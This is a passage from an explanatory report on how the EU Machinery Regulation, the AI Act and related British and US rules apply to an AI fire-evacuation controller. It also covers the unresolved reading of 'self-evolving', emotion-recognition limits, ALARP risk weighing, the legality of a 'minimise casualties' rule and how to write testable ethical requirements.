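A car factory uses electricity but does not supply it, so its evacuation controller falls outside this entry. So does the controller of a chemical works, however dangerous the chemicals are. A power station or waterworks should expect the entry to cover its evacuation controller, although the case is less clear because the owner could argue that guiding workers to an exit does nothing for the supply of power or water. The recitals of the AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, describe safety components as protecting either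 the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. One of their examples, a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, closely resembles an evacuation controller.

The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union noted in 2026 that notified bodies, which are outside assessors, currently have a role for only one kind of listed use, biometric systems. The maker of a power station's controller must therefore meet the requirements for high-risk AI but checks its own compliance.

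If the same controller is also a machinery safety component, the maker may have to follow both laws. The 2026 changes exempted systems from most of the AI Act if they are high-risk because of the machinery they belong to, but included no such exemption for machinery systems that are high-risk because of their use.

Other functions of the plant controller may fall under other entries in Annex III. One entry covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, which could include telling a team leader when somebody makes too many straining movements. Another covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. Guiding firefighters to the wounded comes close, especially if the system decides whom they should reach first.

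### What counts as a safety function

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component must meet all of these conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- It reaches the market independently.
- Its failure endangers people.
- The product can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

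The AI Act's definition is wider. Since July 2026, a component has qualified if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. It need not be sold separately. A maker who checks only the machinery definition may wrongly conclude that a built-in component is not a safety component under either law.

The European Union decided in 2026 that an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This exclusion does not cover software that helps people find an exit in a fire, even if its maker calls it "user assistance", because its purpose is to keep them alive.

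Relabelling the system as "visitor information" does not help the maker either, even though the provider determines the intended purpose. Under another paragraph of the same article, a system is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. In the simulated plant fire, advice to use the wrong door raised the number of casualties from nine to 25. The maker could argue that software which runs as programmed but picks a bad exit has not malfunctioned, and this has some merit because the law does not define a malfunction. But to avoid the definition of a safety component entirely, the maker would also have to claim that a product it sells for emergencies is not meant to reduce danger.

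The exclusion does fit some of the controller's other functions. Keeping heat and noise comfortable may be a matter of convenience, as long as the levels cannot injure anyone. But alerting managers to a motionless worker and halting a machine that may hurt someone are safety functions.

Trade unions fear that the definition will be narrowed further. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The present wording classes such braking systems as high-risk because their failure endangers people, but Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing could exclude them.

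### The dispute over "self-evolving"

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need special assessment procedures. Part A, the stricter part, includes safety components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" or "partially".

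On the narrow reading, "self-evolving behaviour" covers only systems that go on learning after release. The wording supports this, because the phrase would add nothing to "machine learning approaches" if every trained model were self-evolving. The signed text of the law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), also requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its life, and a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve. Recital 55, one of the opening recitals that help to interpret the law, exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment.

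The broad reading also covers networks that were trained before sale and no longer change. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for this reading because the risk comes from how trained models behave, regardless of when they were trained. It expects the category to include pre-trained neural networks and even frozen systems that learned by trial and error. Recital 54 gives this view some support. It justifies outside assessment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems, and a frozen network also depends on its training data and is hard to inspect. The exemption in recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and no engineer programmed the decision boundaries of a trained network.

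Intertek gains from a broad category because it sells assessments, and it cites no official source for its view. In a short summary of the law, EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, uses the broad-sounding phrase "using learning techniques" to describe the AI modules covered, but it does not address the dispute. The Regulation's wording favours the narrow reading, while its stated reasons favour the broad one, so a maker of a frozen network cannot be sure which a court would adopt.

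The European Commission should eventually take a position in its official guide to the Regulation, although the guide will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafting group had still not agreed on its text about AI-supported safety functions.

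People approve each addition to the published plant controller's classifier, so on the narrow reading an addition is probably a software update and not self-evolution. This is less clear if the system writes the new entry itself and the person merely clicks "accept". The design also allows trial-and-error training before release, which would bring the trained part into the category on the broad reading.

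The manufacturer must also include the supervised updates it foresees in its original risk assessment. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change in the course of their work takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. A plant's own engineers could give their employer these duties by rewriting the classifier.

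### Who carries out the assessment

The assessment procedure depends on where the product stands in Annex I. For everything in Part A, the European Union requires a notified body and offers the maker three ways of working with one:

- **Type examination:** the body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches the approved type.
- **Full quality assurance:** the body approves and monitors the maker's quality system.
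- **Unit verification:** the body examines one particular product.

Type examination suits a supplier that sells the same controller to many plants, while unit verification suits a controller built for one plant.

Part B includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", such as the programmable safety controllers that stop a machine when a guard opens. The maker of a logic unit may assess it without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission gives these European standards legal effect by publishing their references, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirmed in its draft April minutes that a notified body is required if the standards are incomplete or the maker has not applied them fully. For products outside Annex I, the maker carries out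 the assessment itself.

The shortage of standards therefore matters as much as the meaning of "self-evolving". In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list standards under the new Regulation. CECE, the construction equipment industry's association, reports in *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of standards from the old Directive. Those standards will help with guards and emergency stops. But in August EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation.

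When a machine contains a self-evolving system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm this, and the Machinery Expert Group has endorsed it. A plant owner who asks for certification of the entire production line may pay for much more than the law requires. The notified body still has to understand how the system interacts with the rest of the line because, for example, it cannot judge a door command without knowing what the door does.

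Finding a suitable body may be difficult. The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since January 2024, but each body may assess only the product categories in its designation. A maker should check those categories in NANDO, the Commission's public database, because a body that certifies presses may have no authority over machine learning. The coordination group has permanent subgroups for woodworking machines, presses, safety components and other products, but none for machine learning. A temporary working group wrote its advice on that subject.

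In November 2025 the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advised that a machinery body could check AI Act requirements without also being a notified body under that Act, if it met certain conditions in the Act, including having enough staff with AI expertise. That advice relied on an article that no longer applies to machinery after the changes of July 2026. The Machinery Regulation still requires machinery bodies to have technically competent staff, but the specific test of AI competence no longer has a legal basis. Until the group revises its advice, makers should ask a body what experience it has with their kind of model.

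### What applies on which date

The Machinery Regulation has no general grace period after 20 January 2027. Products already on the market under the old Directive may stay there, and certificates under the Directive remain valid until they expire. A controller that a company builds for itself never reaches the market, so the rule for products already on the market doesn't cover it. A company that first uses such a controller after 20 January 2027 should plan to meet the new Regulation.

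| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, with no special category for self-evolving systems |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties apply to listed uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for AI-specific requirements to apply under the Machinery Regulation |

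Outside assessment begins more than eighteen months before the more detailed AI requirements, on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, take effect in August 2028. During those months, the general safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply in full, including its provisions on self-evolving behaviour.

These requirements would have come directly from the AI Act if the European Union had not moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, so sector law has to take over its requirements. The Commission must therefore write them into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. The delegated acts must also reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of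 serious incidents. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that period by two more. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's own requirements do not automatically apply instead.

In the meantime, makers may follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act and gain the corresponding presumption of conformity under machinery law. This helps only if such standards exist, and their delay is one reason given in the same 2026 law for postponing the AI Act's duties. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They have a point, because following a standard is voluntary, so a worker could not complain that a maker had ignored an AI requirement that was not yet law.

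A notified body can issue a type-examination certificate under the new Regulation before 20 January 2027, but the maker can use it only from that date. The certificate lasts at most five years from the day of issue, so one issued on 20 June 2026 gives the maker at most four years and five months of use.

The two laws also treat existing designs differently. Under the AI Act, if a maker lawfully places one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. The Machinery Regulation exempts only the individual units already placed on the market, so a supplier that sold a controller in 2026 cannot rely on that sale to exempt a machinery controller it delivers in 2027.

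### Three versions of the plant controller

Suppose the controller stops a production line and operates its motor-driven doors, so it performs a machinery safety function. Engineers could build its decision component in three ways, and the table shows who would assess each version from 20 January 2027. The middle column applies if a supplier sells the controller as a separate logic unit, and the right-hand column applies if the controller is part of a machine outside Annex I.

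| Version | Separate logic unit | Built into an unlisted machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fuzzy rules | The maker, if harmonised standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body | The maker |
| Network frozen at release | Narrow reading: as for fuzzy rules. Broad reading: a notified body | Narrow reading: the maker. Broad reading: a notified body, for the network only |
| Network that keeps learning | A notified body | A notified body, for the learning system only |

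The fuzzy version falls outside Part A because engineers wrote its rules and the software cannot learn. A logic unit with ordinary safety functions might qualify for self-assessment once the Commission has listed the necessary standards. A standard is much less likely to cover an ethical choice between exits, so even this version may need a notified body. If a learning algorithm set the membership functions, the maker should treat the controller the same way as a frozen network, even if the finished rules are easy to read.

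For a frozen network in a separate logic unit, the dispute over "self-evolving" makes little practical difference at present. Without harmonised standards for its AI functions, the maker needs a notified body on either reading. The procedures with a notified body are the same in Parts A and B, so one assessment can satisfy both readings. The dispute matters more for a network built into an unlisted machine or for software sold on its own, because under the narrow reading the maker does the assessment. The Regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" as a safety component, separately from logic units, but does not include it in Annex I.

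The choice of reading also affects whether the new AI requirements will apply in 2028. They will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and one condition for that status is that the product needs an outside assessment. Under the narrow reading, a frozen network in an unlisted machine would therefore not need a notified body or be subject to the AI requirements that the Commission has to add. If the broad reading later prevails, the maker will have sold the product without a compulsory assessment. The maker's safest course is to describe the system to a notified body and the national market surveillance authority before release, and keep their written answers.

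The version that keeps learning falls into Part A on both readings. Its maker must define in advance how its behaviour may evolve and assess the hazards of that evolution. A description such as "The system will adapt to the plant" is too vague, because nobody can assess the hazards of adaptation without limits.

A utility also needs to check whether its controller is an AI system at all. The recitals of the AI Act exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, and the fuzzy version may be such a system. However, notified bodies can seek designation for types of AI that include expert systems, knowledge-based systems and systems based on search and optimisation. A fuzzy controller that also compares exits in a digital twin might be one of these types, so its maker should not assume that hand-written rules take it outside the Act.

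### The train, Great Britain and the United States

Different rules apply to the burning train because the EU's Machinery Regulation excludes rail vehicles, except for machinery mounted on them, such as a crane on a maintenance train. Deciding where to stop is part of operating the train itself, so the regulation doesn't cover it and the meaning of "self-evolving" doesn't matter here. Under the Railway Interoperability Directive, (EU) 2016/797, a main-line train needs authorisation from the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority. Notified bodies check the train against European technical specifications, and an independent assessor reviews how the applicant has managed significant risks. Metros, where many driverless trains run, usually come under national rules instead. Rail is also in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so AI requirements will reach trains through future railway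 legislation.

In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 are based on the old EU Directive, which had no category for self-evolving systems. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 allows ministers to bring British product rules into line with newer EU ones, so a maker has to check which version of the rules applies on the day of sale. Northern Ireland follows EU product law for machinery. Evacuation remains the duty of whoever controls the premises, called the "responsible person" in England and Wales under the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005.

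The United States has no general federal approval procedure for machinery like the EU's. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) puts most duties on the employer. Its rules include a requirement that workers can open exit doors from the inside without keys, tools or special knowledge. A controller that locks a door to keep people away from smoke could therefore break the law even if its prediction is right. OSHA also requires recognised laboratories to approve some kinds of equipment, and local officials decide whether fire alarm systems meet building and fire codes. The Federal Railroad Administration regulates safety-critical control systems for trains on the national network. An American plant owner may need several approvals for the hardware and the building, none of which covers how the system chooses between exits.

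## What regulation already says about the ethical choices

Safety law already settles some choices that an ethical decision component might otherwise make, although it rarely mentions ethics. It limits what a machine may do and how closely an employer may watch workers, and it restricts exposing one person to more risk so that others face less. Designers have to apply these limits first, because the component should compare the consequences of lawful options only.

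### Limits on what the machine may do

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets the safety requirements for machines and a fixed order for reducing risks. The maker must first eliminate a hazard or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk through the machine's design. The maker must then take protective measures, such as adding guards, against the remaining risks. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last. Directive 89/391/EEC similarly requires employers to avoid risks and to tackle the rest at their source.

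Advice on which exit to take therefore comes late in the order. In the simulated plant fire, five people died even with the best advice. The maker should explain why two machines could overload and burn, and the employer should explain why no wall or sprinkler kept the fires apart, before an assessor treats those deaths as the result of a hard ethical choice. If one more fire door would have removed the dilemma, the plant's design is at fault, and better software does not excuse it.

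Annex III also sets requirements for every control system, including one with fixed fuzzy rules. Errors in the system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, so the component may not disable it, even to keep a conveyor moving that would help somebody escape.

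The European Union adds three requirements for control systems that have some degree of autonomy and whose behaviour or "logic" is at least partly self-evolving:

- **Task and movement:** the system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Recording:** software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
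- **Correction:** it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

This wording is broader than the category that requires outside assessment, because it covers "logic" as well as behaviour and does not mention machine learning. A controller that rewrites its own rules by some other method could therefore be subject to these three requirements without needing a notified body for that reason. The requirements do not apply to a controller whose rules never change, however autonomous it is.

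The limit on tasks suits the published plant controller, which chooses from four prepared behaviours. Its makers could define the task as "choose one of these four", and a fifth option the software invented during a fire would then be unlawful. The recording duty is broader than in Trentesaux and Karnouskos's design, because it also covers decisions settled by rules alone. The Regulation also limits the record's purpose to showing an authority that the machine conforms. An employer who wants to use the data to improve the controller, or to find out which workers ignored its advice, needs a separate justification under data protection law.

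Correction is harder to provide in a fire. A supervisor may have a button that cancels the advice, but has only seconds to judge whether the simulation is wrong. The button satisfies the wording of the regulation. It probably helps with an obvious error, such as advice to use a door the supervisor can see burning, but it offers little protection against a subtle one.

Where relevant, self-evolving machines must also tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a form the operators can understand. "Operator" here means anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The duty therefore doesn't cover visitors or office workers in the same building, whom the controller would also send to an exit.

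None of the AI requirements due by August 2028 determines whom a machine should save first. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the threshold for these requirements at present, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

### Limits on watching people

Three of the behaviours proposed for the plant raise the question of how closely an employer may watch workers: detecting tiredness, fever and quarrels.

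Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, though only courts can give a binding interpretation.

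According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the draft guidelines treated sickness and a driver's fatigue as physical states, not emotions. The plant may therefore detect that an operator is tired or feverish without relying on the exception, but it would need the exception for a system that inferred the operator was bored or resentful.

The quarrel detector is harder to classify. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the Commission allows software to detect a smile but counts concluding that the person is happy as emotion recognition. The recitals of the AI Act treat a raised voice like a smile. Reporting "two people are shouting near machine 4" is therefore lawful, but reporting "two angry people near machine 4" might not be. Designers cannot avoid the problem by predicting a fight instead of labelling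 a mood. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission extends the ban to inferring intentions, even though the article itself mentions only emotions.

The safety exception might cover a detector meant to prevent violence, but the Commission reads the exception narrowly. It covers protecting life and health, not property, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. A detector that runs only where fights have occurred, and alerts a guard without naming anyone, is much more likely to qualify than one that scores every worker's mood all day. The same reasoning would probably allow a controller to detect panic during an evacuation, when the danger is immediate and the monitoring lasts minutes.

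The 2026 changes to the AI Act created a gap in its ban on emotion recognition at work. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the few articles that still apply to AI that is high-risk because of the machinery it belongs to. The article containing the ban is not on the list, so on a literal reading such a system would be allowed to infer emotions at work. The legislators may not have intended this, because the European Union justified the change by possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and the Machinery Regulation has no ban on emotion recognition. Relying on the gap would be unwise, and it does not cover a quarrel detector that is not a machinery safety component.

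Monitoring that falls outside the ban may still be high-risk under the employment category, whose duties apply from 2 December 2027. This category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or traits. Adapting a robot to a tired operator could count as allocating tasks. A thermometer alarm with a limit that an engineer sets is probably not AI. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a system in this category.

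Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a worker's temperature is health data, which an employer may process only on specified grounds. Consent is rarely a sound ground at work, because a worker may not feel free to refuse. Another ground is protecting the life of someone who cannot consent. This covers a worker lying motionless on the floor, but not a feverish worker who can still answer a question. For fever, the employer would have to rely on a duty in employment law or on occupational medicine, where the details vary between countries.

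| Proposed behaviour | Ban on inferring emotions | Employment category | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the robot to a tired operator and inform managers | Does not apply to fatigue | Likely to apply | Probably health data; the report to managers is harder to justify than the slower robot |
| Alert managers to a temperature above 39 °C | Does not apply to fever | Unlikely for a fixed alarm | Health data; an alert to the worker or medical staff reveals less |
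| Inform the guard when workers shout, run or fight | Applies if the system infers anger or intent, unless the safety exception covers it | Likely to apply if AI evaluates the behaviour | Constant sound and video recording needs strong reasons |

In the first two cases, the designers could drop the report to managers and keep most of the safety benefit, because the robot can slow down without anybody learning why. The AI Act also lets EU countries and collective agreements give workers stronger protection. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so the same controller may be acceptable in one plant and not in another.

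### Weighing risk against cost and against other risks

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call a risk that passes this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The European Commission argued that the British wording fell short of Directive 89/391/EEC, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

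In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published figures to go with the test:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
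| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Suppose the plant's double fire happens once in 10,000 years and all 37 workers are always on site. With a plain alarm, nine of them die, so the average worker's yearly risk is 9/37 divided by 10,000, or about 1 in 41,000. The westward advice lowers it to 1 in 74,000, and the eastward advice, under which 25 people die, raises it to 1 in 14,800. All three risks fall within the tolerable band, so the controller cannot use the published limits to choose an exit. The ALARP test, however, rules out the eastward advice, because sending people west saves 20 more lives at no extra cost.

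The test also helps decide whether an employer must buy the controller. Compared with a plain alarm, the westward advice saves four lives every 10,000 years, or 0.0004 lives a year. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, an illustrative figure, the benefit is £800 a year, or £16,000 over 20 years. Even if the cost became grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, the employer would not have to spend more than £48,000. A £500,000 controller would be compulsory only if it also prevented deaths in many other emergencies.

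ALARP gives less guidance on sharing risk among people. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) note that much safety guidance outside the nuclear industry requires only that the overall risk be ALARP and offers little help with balancing one risk against another. They argue that a designer who moves risk from some people to others must justify the transfer explicitly, even if the total risk falls. One of their examples is compulsory vaccination, which reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

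They also describe several ways of balancing risks. "Fairness in improvement" seeks a similar reduction for every risk, while "fairness in outcome" reduces the greatest risk first. Menon and Alexander apply these ideas to the separate risks of a system, but they work for groups of people too. Suppose 30 workers are near one end of a plant and seven are near the other, and the controller can choose among four evacuation plans with these invented risks of death:

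| Plan | Each of the 30 | Each of the 7 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm, for comparison | 10% | 40% | 5.80 |
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.40 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 4.40 |
| C | 5% | 35% | 3.95 |
| D | 1% | 43% | 3.31 |

Fairness in improvement favours plan C, which lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points, while fairness in outcome favours plan B, which helps the seven workers in most danger. A controller that minimises casualties picks plan D, which results in 0.09 fewer expected deaths than plan A. However, D is the only plan that makes anyone worse off than the plain alarm does, because it raises the risk to those seven workers.

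Safety engineers already consider the number of deaths when they grade accidents. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) reproduces a risk matrix from IEC 61508 that classes one death as "critical" and several deaths as "catastrophic". At a frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, one death is rated "undesirable" and several deaths "unacceptable". Engineers can use the matrix to decide which accidents to prevent most urgently, but it does not authorise them to cause a smaller accident to prevent a larger one.

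Lopez-Miguel assigns a numerical penalty to a crash so that an autonomous car can calculate whether to run a red light. For a 50-minute journey, a one-minute wait and a crash probability of five in a million, the car stops if the penalty exceeds about 78.4 and drives on if it is lower. His method shows how much risk a given penalty allows, but it also lets the car break the law when the penalty is low enough. A component built to comply with the law should first remove prohibited options and then compare only those that remain.

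### Approval rules that forbid weighing people by who they are

Road vehicle law contains a rare example of an ethical rule that a product must meet to be approved. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG), added in 2021, requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

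Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has an almost identical ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also prohibits the system from putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. A manufacturer therefore cannot promise buyers that the car will always protect its occupants first.

In Germany, the manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements, along with documents such as a risk assessment and a system description. Under the EU rules, the approval authority audits the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management, and tests the vehicle's driving behaviour. Neither regime appears to prescribe a test specifically for the ethical rule, but an assessor can look for evidence in the design. For example,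 if the path-planning software receives only positions, speeds and the category "person", it has no data on age or sex to use in its decisions.

That evidence would not show whether the car's cameras miss children more often than adults, which would put children in more danger even though nobody gave them a lower weight. The ban covers deliberate weighting, and finding this inequality takes separate tests of the sensors.

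These road rules are a sensible model for a factory, although they do not bind one. The plant's positioning system may identify each worker, so a designer could make the controller favour managers or staff who are expensive to replace, which a similar rule would forbid. The rule should still allow the controller to take account of a person's wheelchair use, because Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to protect especially sensitive groups against the dangers that affect them. The controller may use this information to predict how long the person will take to escape, but not to treat their life as worth less.

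Minimising casualties makes this distinction hard to maintain. If the time needed to bring one slow worker to safety could instead save two fast ones, a system that minimises casualties will always leave the slow worker behind, even if it weights all workers equally. EU employment law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. An employer would have to show that the plant had no reasonable alternative, such as a refuge or a wider door.

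The approach in aviation is broader and less strict. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to carry out an ethics-based assessment, which covers questions such as whether users may rely on the system too much, whether it respects data protection law, whether it creates unfair bias and whether staff may lose skills. The paper is guidance and does not specify how a system should choose between lives.

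The German rule covers one narrow question but gives an assessor a definite reason to refuse approval. EASA's assessment covers far more, but an applicant can complete it without committing to any particular decision. Its question about lost skills is still useful for the plant. If workers come to depend on the guidance and forget where the exits are, a power failure could leave them worse off than if they had never had the guidance.

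### Would "minimise casualties" be lawful?

No court appears to have ruled on an evacuation controller of this kind, so the legality of its rule depends on more general law. There is a good case that the rule is lawful, because safety law is intended to reduce deaths and the controller is not designed to harm anyone. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister rejected offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

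The workers might also agree to the rule in advance. In the simulated fire, accepting the rule reduces the risk of dying from about 24% to 14% for a worker who could be anywhere in the plant when the fire starts. This argument depends on workers being interchangeable. Someone who always works beside the east door may face a greater risk from the westward advice in every such fire, and would then have no selfish reason to accept the rule.

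The treatment of that worker is also the rule's main legal problem. An employer owes a duty to each worker, and Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to enable workers in serious, imminent danger to leave and reach a place of safety. Sending someone away from a usable exit towards greater danger so that others survive is hard to reconcile with this duty. It also differs from failing to rescue someone, because the worker would have been safer without the advice.

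German law is especially strict about trading lives. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft with innocent people on board, even to save more people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. The comparison has limits, because an employer is not the state, a loudspeaker message does not kill anyone directly, and workers can ignore advice, whereas the passengers could not escape. But workers can make a real choice only if they know what the advice means. Most people who hear "leave by the west door" will assume that it is the safest way out for them. If the controller has data showing that another exit is safer for them, the message misleads them.

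Defenders of the rule can point out that human rescuers also make tragic choices, but the law often makes allowances for someone who has to decide in seconds. Menon and Alexander observe that the designers of an autonomous system work without that pressure, so the public may hold them to a higher standard. A court could reasonably apply a higher standard too when judging a rule that engineers discussed, wrote down and tested months before the fire.

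On balance, these arguments are against making "minimise casualties" the controller's only rule. The rule is much easier to defend with a limit that the controller must not knowingly send anyone on a route more dangerous for them than the one they would otherwise take. The controller then minimises expected deaths among the remaining options. In the example of the 30 and seven workers, this excludes plan D and selects plan A, which has 0.09 more expected deaths than plan D. A test of the limit needs a margin for prediction errors and results for each person instead of a single total.

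The limit need not lead to more deaths in practice. Trentesaux and Karnouskos tested only advice that sent all the workers to the same door. Since the plant can locate each worker, it could send those near the east door to that door and the rest to the west door, if both routes are usable. This might save more people than the 32 in their best result, but nobody has simulated it.

Door commands leave less room for argument than messages, because a worker cannot ignore a locked door. Suppose closing and locking a door would trap one worker but keep smoke away from 30 others. Directive 89/654/EEC requires that anyone who needs an emergency door can open it easily and immediately, so locking one is unlawful regardless of how many people it would protect. A self-closing fire door that people can still push open holds back most of the smoke without trapping anyone.

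A conflict remains when a safe route is too narrow for everybody. Suppose a staircase can take 30 people before smoke fills it, and all 37 workers would head for it. Unless some of them take a more dangerous way out, they may all be caught in the queue. A strict version of the limit does not resolve this, because each worker's chance of escaping without advice depends on what the others do. The employer could give priority to those closest to the stairs or draw lots in advance, and should agree the method with the workers. Building a wider staircase would be better, and is what the first step in the Machinery Regulation's order of measures means here.

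## Writing ethical requirements that can be tested

"Help people escape" is a reasonable aim for an evacuation controller, but an assessor cannot mark it as met or not met. A testable version might read: "Within 10 seconds of a confirmed fire, the controller tells every worker whose position it knows which exit to take." Once the designers have defined "confirmed" and "knows", a tester can trigger the detectors, time the messages and fail the controller if any message is late. To turn the aim into a testable requirement, the designers have to find out what could harm people and what those people value, write rules with their exceptions, define each vague word in measurable terms, and check the rules against one another.

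### Finding the hazards and the values

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm, including harm to psychological well-being and to society. Designers list the possible sources of such harm, called ethical hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide how to reduce it. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, starts from values instead. Designers ask the people affected by the system what matters to them, rank the answers, and derive requirements that they can trace back to a value.

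In the plant, a hazard list might include workers who rely on the guidance and forget where the exits are. The employer could then require every worker to leave the building without guidance in a yearly drill. This requirement can be tested even though it concerns the employer and not the software. In the interviews, a wheelchair user might object to a loudspeaker announcing her route to everyone. A requirement to address this is that the controller sends step-free directions only to the worker's own device.

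Both standards describe a process, so a company can follow either and still write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system shall treat workers fairly". Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. Rule languages have since made this possible for small sets of requirements, although people still have to translate the standard into rules.

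### The form of a rule

The best-developed of these languages is for SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. The method goes back to *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a longer process, in which the designers list what the system can sense and do, write the rules with lawyers, ethicists and users, check the rules, build the system and verify that it complies. If the designers cannot complete a stage, they should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

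The designers turn a principle into a rule by finding something the system can detect that stands in for the principle. For a care robot, respect for autonomy becomes "the person agrees", which the robot can check with speech recognition. One of its rules is that when a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

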